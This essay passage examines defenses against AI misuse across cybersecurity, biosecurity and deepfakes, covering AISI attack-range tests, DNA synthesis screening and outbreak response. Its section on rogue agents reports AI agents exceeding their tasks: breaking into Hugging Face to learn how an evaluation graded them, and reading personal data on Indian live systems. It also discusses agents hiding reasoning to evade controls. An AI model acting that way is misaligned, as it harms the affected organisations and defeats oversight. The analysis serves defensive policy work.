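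If attackers are likely to use only 5% of the 600 flaws, and the technicians can tell which ones, the technicians need to install just 30 patches a month and have time to spare. But AI also helps attackers exploit more flaws. If the share rises to 20%, there are 120 urgent patches a month, and the technicians fall behind again. Suppliers often bundle many patches into one update, which saves installation work but makes it harder to tell which patch caused the problem when something breaks.

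The surge might also be temporary, because AI may be clearing a backlog of flaws that people missed for years in old software. Simonovich doubts that defenders will ever finish, because new weaknesses keep appearing in systems that were secure a few days earlier. Even if he's wrong, defenders have to get through the backlog first.

How long does it take to fix a known problem at the moment? SC Media gives these figures:

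- The median time to fix exploited flaws in edge devices, such as the firewalls between a network and the internet, is 32 days.
- It is 94 days when security staff need developers to deal with passwords or keys exposed on GitHub.
- It rises to 267 days when third parties are involved.

SC Media doesn't name its source for these figures, so they are only a rough guide. It also cites a 2019 study in which 88% of respondents said they had to coordinate with people outside their team to patch a vulnerability, which delayed patches by 12 days on average. A better AI model wouldn't remove those delays, because they come from waiting for other people.

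Attackers can act within days of a security advisory. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* describes an investigation by the security firm GreyNoise into attacks on PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Four days after a security advisory in August 2026, an attacker began to prepare an automated campaign, and less than four hours later had broken into the first victim's system. GreyNoise eventually identified at least 440 compromised installations at 395 organizations in 48 countries.

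An organization that installed the patch within three days would have been safe from this attacker, while one that took 32 days would have been exposed for four weeks. Britain's NCSC now tells organizations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. That is good advice, but it's hard to see how most organizations could follow it for every patch and still test each one properly.

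The PaperCut attacks also show that a missing patch doesn't always lead to disaster. The attacker gained administrator control of the wider network at only 12 of the 395 organizations, about 3%, and a firewall stopped at least one attempt. Some of the others may have had better internal barriers, or the attacker may not have tried very hard. Eurasia Review concludes that organizations should rely less on indiscriminate patching. It recommends limiting remote access, agreeing in advance on temporary restrictions, containing intrusions quickly and checking that recovery works.

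Slow installation is therefore a serious problem for patching, but a smaller one for resilience as a whole, which also includes containment and recovery.

### What the British tests measured

AISI tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks by running them on simulated company networks. Attacking one of these, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first model to finish it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero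 Energy* (2026) covered a much harder network.

| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
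| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The rise from three successes in ten attempts to six could be luck, because three in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But the newer version of Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, a network with industrial equipment that the earlier version had failed to finish.

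The networks in the April and May tests were easy targets. The models started with access to the networks, nobody was defending them, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself.

Zero Energy removed some of these advantages. AISI built it with a security company, gave it much stronger protections and planted no route for the models to find. The models had to do their own research and build or repair their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra's.

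The December test still had important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organizations now use. A setup mistake by AISI also let the models start further inside the network than intended, though without any passwords. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test future models from both inside and outside the network.

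Peter Haigh, a senior NCSC official, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also said that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

AISI separately estimates the length of cyber task that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means growth of nearly six times a year instead of nearly three. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. The test includes only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time, so AISI can't tell how much further the model's abilities extend.

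According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks cyber attack abilities are increasingly a by-product of general progress in areas such as programming and autonomy. If so, developers will find it hard to make a model that excels at writing software but can't be used to attack it.

Tests that measure only how well a model can attack systems can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from it, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor think matters. A fairer test would let defenders use the model first and give them a realistic amount of time to fix the weaknesses it finds before the attack begins.

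### Organizations that can't keep up

Narayanan and Kapoor single out schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as places with weak defenses that will be at real risk. A technology company can often patch a product the same day, but a power company first has to check that the patch works with equipment it can't easily switch off. Simonovich says almost nobody has the money or staff to upgrade everything at once.

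Small organizations also run machines that people don't usually think of as computers. Eurasia Review describes attacks on internet-connected refrigeration controllers at about 700 French supermarkets. A supermarket may have no one responsible for patching these controllers.

In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor propose AI-assisted red-teaming for these organizations, in which authorized testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also propose bug bounties that cover more than technology companies' products. They want the federal government to fund the work, build early warning systems and pass information quickly to the people who need it.

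If it costs a few hundred dollars for an AI agent to search a network for weaknesses, as in the Zero Energy test, even a small school district could afford it. But a long list of weaknesses does little for a school whose only technician has no time to fix them, and a bug bounty would make the list longer. Money for repairs, or for people to make them, probably matters more than money for finding weaknesses.

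When a patch doesn't exist or has to wait, Simonovich recommends stopgaps such as allowing only approved programs to run, dividing the network into separate parts and saving copies of known safe settings. NCSC adds that organizations should disconnect anything that doesn't need to be online, and take old systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them properly. Taking an old system offline is harder for a hospital when it runs a medical scanner that patients need.

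Smaller organizations could also hand more of their security work to a large supplier. A school that uses a big company's email service doesn't have to patch its own mail server. This would help a lot against everyday attacks, but it conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for decentralization, because a flaw in the service would affect every school that uses it.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't say what their program would cost, and neither they nor Simonovich reports results from schools or hospitals that have tried these measures. Narayanan and Kapoor call existing efforts, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants, important but insufficient. The only action in Congress they could point to was a letter in which representatives asked the federal government to coordinate better on cyber risks.

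Baloo worries that restrictions on capable models would widen the gap between rich organizations and everyone else, since security teams are always short of time, people and tools. Her company has an interest in wide access, but she also fairly describes the case for restrictions, which is that they slow down people who couldn't carry out a sophisticated attack without such models. A school has some hope of stopping these less skilled attackers.

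### When the intruder is an AI agent

Several times in 2026, AI agents broke into real systems without anyone telling them to. These incidents tested Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that defenses against misuse would also protect against misaligned AI.

The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents were trying to find out how an evaluation graded them. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out.

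On October 15, 2026, the Indian cybersecurity agency CERT-In warned that AI agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks during research and evaluation and reached the live systems of Indian organizations, where they read business records that included personal data. None of the organizations detected the access themselves, according to Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems*, and they learned of it only because the AI companies disclosed it. *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (Aryan, 2026) reports that "most" were unaware, but The Indian Express, like Mint, says none of them knew. The public still doesn't know which companies' agents were involved or whose systems they entered.

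The Indian cases give Narayanan and Kapoor considerable support. The agents got in through ordinary lapses, such as passwords left in public code and accounts with more access than they needed. CERT-In found similar lapses behind a separate campaign by criminals who used AI tools to make money. Fixing these lapses would have better protected an organization against both. Sandeep Shukla, who directs an information technology institute in Hyderabad, told The Indian Express that none of the attacks needed an unprecedented AI capability, and he blamed the organizations for failing to do their job.

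A criminal who wants a ransom eventually has to reveal himself to the victim, but an agent that reads some records and moves on may give the victim no reason to look for a break-in. In the criminal campaign, AI cut the time between the first break-in and the final damage from days to a few hours, so a company that reviews its logs once a week would notice the break-in too late to prevent the damage.

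AISI had its own incident, which went better. AISI explains that it was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. The models had internet access, and some of their safety filters were off. Mobile Europe's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents attempt cyber attacks in UK test* reports that on July 28 AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and found that some agents had taken unexpected and potentially harmful actions. AISI knew it was running powerful agents, so it had a reason to watch that an ordinary company wouldn't have.

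Kapoor and Narayanan see these incidents mainly as security failures. They agree with security professionals that OpenAI took inadequate precautions, and they say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. These methods belong to a field called AI control, which tries to limit and monitor what a system can do even if it is misaligned. They don't think the problem is solved, because control will have to improve as agents do. They want more research, tools that companies can readily use, and changes inside the companies so that people actually use them. (They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.)

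They admit they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a particular area such as cybersecurity. These admissions are significant because the original theory says harms arise mainly when people put AI to use, but an agent that breaks out of a test can cause harm without going through the slow process of adoption.

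But they think the incidents support another part of their theory, that dangerous behavior will become visible before it becomes catastrophic. The agents did fairly little harm and were bad at covering their tracks, and the public reacted strongly. This evidence is obviously skewed, because we mostly know about the agents that somebody caught, and in India nobody would have known if the developers had said nothing.

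Kapoor and Narayanan report that alignment researchers expect alignment to get harder as agents learn to hide their reasoning, making incidents like these more common and more damaging. Known controls would have stopped the agents of July 2026, but on this view later agents may understand the controls and avoid them. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an extra dollar spent on control will probably achieve more than one spent on alignment, and that people should address specific dangers instead of treating every rogue agent as a potential catastrophe.

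The Zero Energy test gives the alignment researchers some support. Experts designed that network to be secure but made one mistake in the setup, and the models exploited it. Engineers who build a sealed environment for testing an AI can make the same kind of mistake. But nobody was watching during the test, and monitoring is an essential part of control.

Some critics of the normal technology view reach similar conclusions about policy. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, calls it deeply wrong to think that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs, but accepts that the essay's policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that defenders need to keep advancing precisely because AI isn't normal.

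The claim that the same defenses work against both threats therefore holds fairly well for outside intruders who exploit ordinary weaknesses. It is weaker for an AI agent that the company itself installed. Such an agent already has a password and permission to be there, so patches and firewalls won't stop it. Limiting what each account can do would help, as long as the agent can't get around the limits.

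### What the agencies advise

The day after CERT-In's advisory, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. Their document calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order tells federal agencies to use that term in official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The term doesn't imply that the agencies hold the superintelligence view.

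The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a case in which an attacker tricks the agent doesn't count, because someone did instruct the agent. The distinction helps developers work out what went wrong, but it makes little difference to the organization whose files the agent has read.

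The practices cover the whole incident:

- **Before it,** developers should give agents only the access they need, allow connections only to approved addresses, and assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before a training run starts.
- **During it,** developers should have ways to notice an agent outside its limits and to shut it down, including when the monitoring itself fails.
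- **After it,** they should preserve the evidence, check that the controls work before restarting the agents, and share what happened with the government and, where appropriate, the public.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that before relying on the controls, developers should have people and AI systems try to defeat them. These measures are close to what Kapoor and Narayanan mean by control. They also put much of the protection inside AI companies, further upstream than the defenses the two authors emphasized in 2025.

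CERT-In also advises organizations to search their code and settings for exposed passwords, replace any they find, shut down services they no longer use, require a second proof of identity and keep activity logs for at least 180 days. After an intrusion, it advises them to treat their systems as compromised until investigators have cleared them. In the criminal campaign, victims that had only partly fixed their weaknesses suffered a second, larger attack within days. CERT-In recommends that AI developers enforce limits in the network itself rather than rely on instructions to the model.

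NIST also plans to update its general guidance on incident response to cover both attacks on AI systems and harm from AI systems that malfunction. Participants in the workshop that led to the plan warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Responders may then have to let software isolate a machine without human approval, and accept that it will sometimes isolate the wrong one.

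Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the American practices leave the victims exposed. He co-founded a security company and so has a commercial interest in the argument, but the gap is real. Apart from existing legal duties, developers can choose whether to report what their agents did. An organization that hasn't noticed an intrusion still depends on the AI company to tell it.

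## Biosecurity: blocking the physical steps and limiting an outbreak

A cyberattack can happen entirely on computers, but someone who wants to start an epidemic has to make or steal a pathogen. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may lower some of the information barriers, but argue that an attacker still needs materials, specialized equipment and tacit know-how, the skill that people learn by doing and can't easily write down.

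Governments can guard those steps now without controlling AI. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tracking who has access to dangerous materials, using AI to assess the risk of new compounds, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make something dangerous with AI's help. These measures work whether the attacker learned from a chatbot or a textbook. They all come before anyone falls ill, so society also needs a way to detect and slow an outbreak if they fail.

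### Novices in a laboratory

AI seems more likely to remove the know-how barrier than the other two. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, though answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of how much the difference matters. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to complete tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.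 Participants received training in safety and in using AI models, but not in biology.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% is the true rate without AI, the interval is consistent with AI lowering it to about 1.6% or raising it to about 17%, so the trial doesn't show that AI made no difference. Active Site ran the trial, and its *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, at 7.8%.

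The AI group did slightly better on finer measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and those in the AI group who succeeded did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

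Narayanan and Kapoor would say that AI didn't help more because a chatbot can't give anyone hands-on skills. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation. But SecureBio and RAND, two research organizations, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Hong and colleagues saw the same problem in one of the tasks.

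How long the result will hold depends on why the novices failed. Better models will help them if the problem was misleading answers from the models, but may not help much if it was the novices' own clumsiness. The trial used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the frontier, so it provides little evidence about what a novice could do today.

The trial also removed two of Narayanan and Kapoor's three barriers by giving every participant a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. About 6% of these novices completed the core tasks, mostly without needing AI. Although small, this share suggests that society should guard materials and equipment rather than count on a lack of skill.

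Automation may also make hands-on skill less important. *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, in the Hindustan Times, describes an experiment in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram, though people still had to keep the laboratory running.

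### What the developers say about their own models

AI companies have been more cautious than the trial alone would justify. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

By 2026 the concern had widened to more capable attackers. Anthropic's June system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, but outsiders can't easily check that judgment.

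If Anthropic is right, that weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which works best for amateurs who have no laboratory and have never grown a cell. A government weapons program can buy equipment, hire trained staff and perhaps make its own DNA. Physical barriers never did much to stop such a program, so its main obstacle may be a lack of the expertise that a model can supply. Safeguards inside models are therefore more useful here than against phishing, at least for models that aren't open-weight.

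### Checking who buys DNA

Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from companies. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* points out that, unlike other laboratory supplies, synthetic DNA could let someone make a pathogen without a live sample. Biology therefore has at least a partial bottleneck of a kind that AI lacks.

A supplier makes two checks. Software compares each order with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If an order matches, the supplier checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the sequence, as many vaccine researchers do. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent policies agree on verifying every customer's identity but asking about legitimacy and intended use only when an order contains a sequence of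 concern, which keeps the burden on most customers small.

Suppliers started screening orders voluntarily. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* reports that in 2006 someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier without adequate vetting. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, promoted screening, but for decades nobody could force a supplier to take part.

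Cost is a major reason many suppliers still don't check whether their customers are legitimate. The check isn't expensive, at a reported £0.95 per order for gene-length DNA. A supplier with 100,000 such orders a year would pay £95,000. But a competitor that skips the check saves that money, which is a good reason to require every supplier to check.

### The law in the United States, Britain and the European Union

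| Place | Measure | Who has to follow it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSTM-6, a White House policy | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Issued November 5, 2026; full force in October 2027 |
| United States | Two bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Suppliers of synthetic DNA | Pending in Congress |
| United Kingdom | Government screening guidance | Nobody, though it addresses all users and suppliers | Published October 8, 2024 |
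| European Union | Part of the proposed Biotech Act | Suppliers, if the EU adopts it | Proposed by the European Commission in December 2025 |

The American government published the world's first national screening guidance in 2010, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. In 2024 it made screening a condition of federal research money. President Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace the 2024 framework within 90 days, and they finished 15 months late.

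The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, describes the policy that replaces the 2024 framework in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers with federal funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* notes that the first stage of the 2024 framework would have covered only orders of 200 nucleotides or more.

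NIST will write the screening rules and test whether the software works, whereas suppliers used to vouch for themselves. The penalties should make universities take the rules seriously. An institution can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and a single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

But the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a terrorist presumably wouldn't have federal funding. An estimated 25% of the research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to.

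王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports what American biosecurity experts think of the new US policy on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have enough money to do all the required work in a short time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomes the policy, but finds some key terms vague and expects it to create a huge amount of work for biosafety officers. A later administration could revise the policy, since it isn't a law.

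Congress could close the funding gap. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen their orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). NTI wants Congress to combine it with the House bill and pass the result early in the next Congress.

The idea has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter signed by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates, security experts and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. The DNA makers' support is more impressive than that of the AI companies, which give up little by signing because others would do the screening and recordkeeping.

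The British guidance covers more people than the American policy because it applies regardless of who funds them, but it carries no penalties. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes how the guidance works. Customers say when an order contains a sequence of concern, and for some organisms they have to prove that they may legally have it. Suppliers verify the customer's identity for every order and ask customers to update their information every 18 months.

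The European proposal would go further than guidance, but it takes effect only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it. Until then, EU law leaves screening to the suppliers.

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* points out that other countries have no screening framework. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but no country has to adopt it. Because suppliers can ship DNA across borders, one country's rules protect it only partly. Hindustan Times suggests that India could offer affordable maintenance of biosecurity safeguards to laboratories in India and across the Global South, which might expand coverage more than another standard would.

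### Can screening keep up with AI-designed biology?

Screening software looks for known dangers, so it might miss something new. An October 2025 study in *Science* tested this with proteins that AI had redesigned. In computer tests, some of the sequences got past the software that suppliers use, according to Hindustan Times. The study didn't show that any of the designs would be dangerous. Screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared.

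This is a good example of what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience. The fix probably went more smoothly than most software patches because it had to reach the companies that screen DNA rather than thousands of hospitals.

Screening software will need more such fixes. In August 2026 *Science* published a study in which AI designed the complete genomes of 16 working viruses. They infect only bacteria and may lead to new treatments, but the study shows that design tools can now produce whole viruses. Screening software that passes a test this year may fail it next year. Somebody has to pay for the updates, check that they work and make sure suppliers install them, and so far NIST's part of this depends on Congress funding it.

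### Machines and dangerous materials

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees an order. The new American policy requires the machine to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. This is a good solution for new machines, but Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about the many that laboratories already own. The policy encourages manufacturers to replace old machines or buy them back but doesn't require it, so the gap may remain for as long as those machines are in use.

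Gronvall also points out that people can get a dangerous pathogen without buying synthetic DNA. Governments therefore control the pathogens themselves. In the United States, laboratories that hold the most dangerous ones, called select agents, have to register with the government, and export controls limit what companies can send abroad. Registered laboratories bear much of the cost because they have to pay for secure facilities, record keeping and background checks.

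These controls can't do much about a trusted person who misuses authorized access. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army laboratory, though outside experts questioned some of the evidence. If the FBI was right, checking DNA orders would not have helped.

Enforcement is also patchy. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it. It adds that the Defense Department shipped live anthrax to laboratories for years, and that officials have found unlicensed laboratories only by accident. None of these problems has much to do with AI, so fixing them would be worthwhile however AI develops.

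### Noticing an outbreak early

If an attacker gets past all this, the next defense is to detect the outbreak quickly. Doctors may notice an unusual illness, but the first cases of a new disease can look like flu.

Wastewater monitoring can work even if no infected person sees a doctor. Infected people shed the pathogen's genetic material into sewers, and public health laboratories test samples from treatment plants. The cheaper tests check for specific known pathogens. Sequencing reads whatever genetic material is in the sample, so it can also reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up a national wastewater program in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

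One sewage sample covers everyone connected to the sewer, which makes monitoring cheap per person. The monitoring misses people with septic tanks and most people in countries with few sewers. Sequencing costs more than a targeted test because almost all the genetic material in sewage comes from harmless sources, so the laboratory has to read a great deal of it to find a rare virus.

Early detection matters because outbreaks grow exponentially at first. Suppose infections double every four days, and sequencing finds the pathogen when 1,000 people have it, while doctors would have found it at 32,000. The difference is five doublings, so sequencing gains 20 days, which is enough time to hand out masks and warn hospitals but not to develop a vaccine.

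The bigger gap may come after a sequencing system detects something strange. Someone has to work out whether it's dangerous, and officials who have seen several false alarms may wait for sick patients before they act. AI might help assess the danger. The startup Radical Numerics claims its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection.

Knowing who released a pathogen would also help, since people are less likely to attack if they expect to be caught. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense thinks that attribution has improved since 2001 but that the United States still isn't fully ready to identify who is responsible for the next attack. AI-designed pathogens could make attribution harder.

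### Limiting the spread

Vaccines are the best-known response, but they take a long time to develop and produce. The United States authorized its first COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, which was very fast by historical standards. Companies then had to manufacture billions of doses. In the example above, 1,000 infections would become about a million within 40 days, so other measures have to limit the outbreak until a vaccine is available.

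The aim is to lower the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if this number is above 1 and shrinks if it's below 1. Suppose it starts at 3. Masks that halve transmission would lower it to 1.5, so the outbreak would still grow, but more slowly. If cleaner indoor air halved transmission again, the number would fall to 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the outbreak would die out.

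Neither measure has to be very effective, but both depend on people using them. If only 60% of people wear masks, the reduction from masks might be about 30% instead of 50%. Each infected person would then infect an average of 3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.05 others, and the outbreak would keep growing slowly.

Governments and hospitals stockpile masks, other protective equipment and medicines. These are useful from the first day of an outbreak, and masks work against most airborne pathogens, including unidentified ones. These stockpiles are hard to keep full. The American government used up much of its supply of high-quality masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and hadn't properly replaced it when COVID-19 arrived. Supplies also expire, and legislatures can easily cut spending on supplies that nobody has needed for ten years.

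Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light improve indoor air and protect everyone in the room, including people who would never wear a mask. Funding these measures is hard because the owners of millions of schools, offices and shops have to pay for them, while most of the benefit goes to the people who use the buildings.

Medicine can do much to limit the harm from a pathogen that doesn't spread between people. The anthrax letters of 2001 couldn't start an epidemic, but they infected 22 people and killed five. About 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics, and decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million.

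### Can defense win?

Pessimists argue that defenders have to stop every attack, because a single release of a contagious pathogen could start an epidemic. AI could make this worse. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten people a year try to cause an epidemic and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% a year. If AI increases the number of people who try to 100 and doubles each one's chance, the annual chance rises to 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%.

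If controls on DNA, equipment and materials stopped nine out of ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the risk would fall to about 2% a year. That is a large improvement, and it requires no restrictions on AI. But 2% a year adds up to about 18% over a decade, which is too high for a pandemic. Safeguards in the models would be worth having if they could also halve the number of people who attempt an attack.

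An attack consists of many steps and fails if any one of them fails, so it's also a bit misleading to say that an attacker needs only one success. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, more than half of the participants grew cells, but only about one in 17 completed all three core tasks. A real attacker would also have to obtain the materials without attracting attention. Many attackers would presumably give up or choose an easier weapon.

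The case for detection and response is stronger, because they may pay for themselves even if nobody ever attacks. Natural pandemics have a track record, which Narayanan and Kapoor say AI catastrophes lack. Two very severe pandemics began in a little over a century, in 1918 and 2020, which suggests a chance of roughly 2% a year. If such a pandemic costs $10 trillion, the expected loss is $200 billion a year. A program that reduced the damage by a tenth would be worth $20 billion a year, before counting any protection against terrorists. The $10 trillion and the tenth are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong for the program to be a waste of money.

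Gronvall makes the same point with fewer numbers. She considers DNA screening necessary but only one of many tools, and she wants more money for vaccines, hospital preparedness and other measures that would help in a pandemic of any origin.

This argument doesn't apply to DNA screening, because natural outbreaks don't involve anyone ordering DNA. The benefit of screening has to come from preventing deliberate attacks and perhaps some accidents. But it's also one of the cheapest measures, so even someone who thinks such attacks are very unlikely could support it.

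The argument also doesn't show that defenses built for natural pandemics would be enough against an attack. Someone might release a pathogen in several cities at once, or choose one that existing drugs don't treat. A stockpile that would last through the first wave of a flu pandemic could then run out within weeks. Governments that buy masks and vaccines for natural pandemics will also protect against many attacks at no extra cost, but not necessarily against the worst ones.

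How well these defenses work therefore depends on the attacker and the pathogen. Physical barriers are still useful against amateurs, and governments can strengthen them cheaply. Good medical preparation can limit the damage from anthrax or a similar pathogen. A well-resourced group with a contagious pathogen is much harder to stop, because it can get past most of the checks and vaccines would take months. The case for also restricting what AI models will help with is strongest for this kind of attack.

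## Information systems: deception, persuasion and impersonation

Deceiving people takes only a message, a way to deliver it, and someone who will believe it or send money. AI makes the message easy to produce, so most defenses act on the delivery or the recipient. The right defense depends on whether the deceiver wants to fool a crowd, persuade one person, or impersonate someone the victim trusts.

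| Problem | Generation | Distribution | Result | Where a defense can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False content for many people | A fake video of a candidate | Posts, shares and recommendations | Voters believe it | Records of origin, platforms, training, journalism |
| Persuasion of one person | A chatbot fits its arguments to the person's replies | A long private conversation | The person changes his mind | The model's developer, access to messaging services |
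| Impersonation for fraud | A cloned voice or a fake executive | A call, message or video meeting | The victim pays | A check through a second channel, a delay before payment |

These defenses overlap very little. For example, labeling campaign videos does not protect a grandmother from a scammer who clones her grandson's voice to ask for bail money.

### What 78 election deepfakes showed

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, recording or video made with AI. Before the 2024 elections, many people expected deepfakes to mislead voters on a large scale. Kapoor and Narayanan checked this prediction in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in December 2024. *AI as Normal Technology* still lists it as an application of their framework.

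They examined all 78 cases that the magazine WIRED had collected from elections around the world that year. For each case, they judged whether anyone had meant to deceive and, if so, estimated what it would have cost to make similar content without AI, for example by hiring a photo editor or a voice actor.

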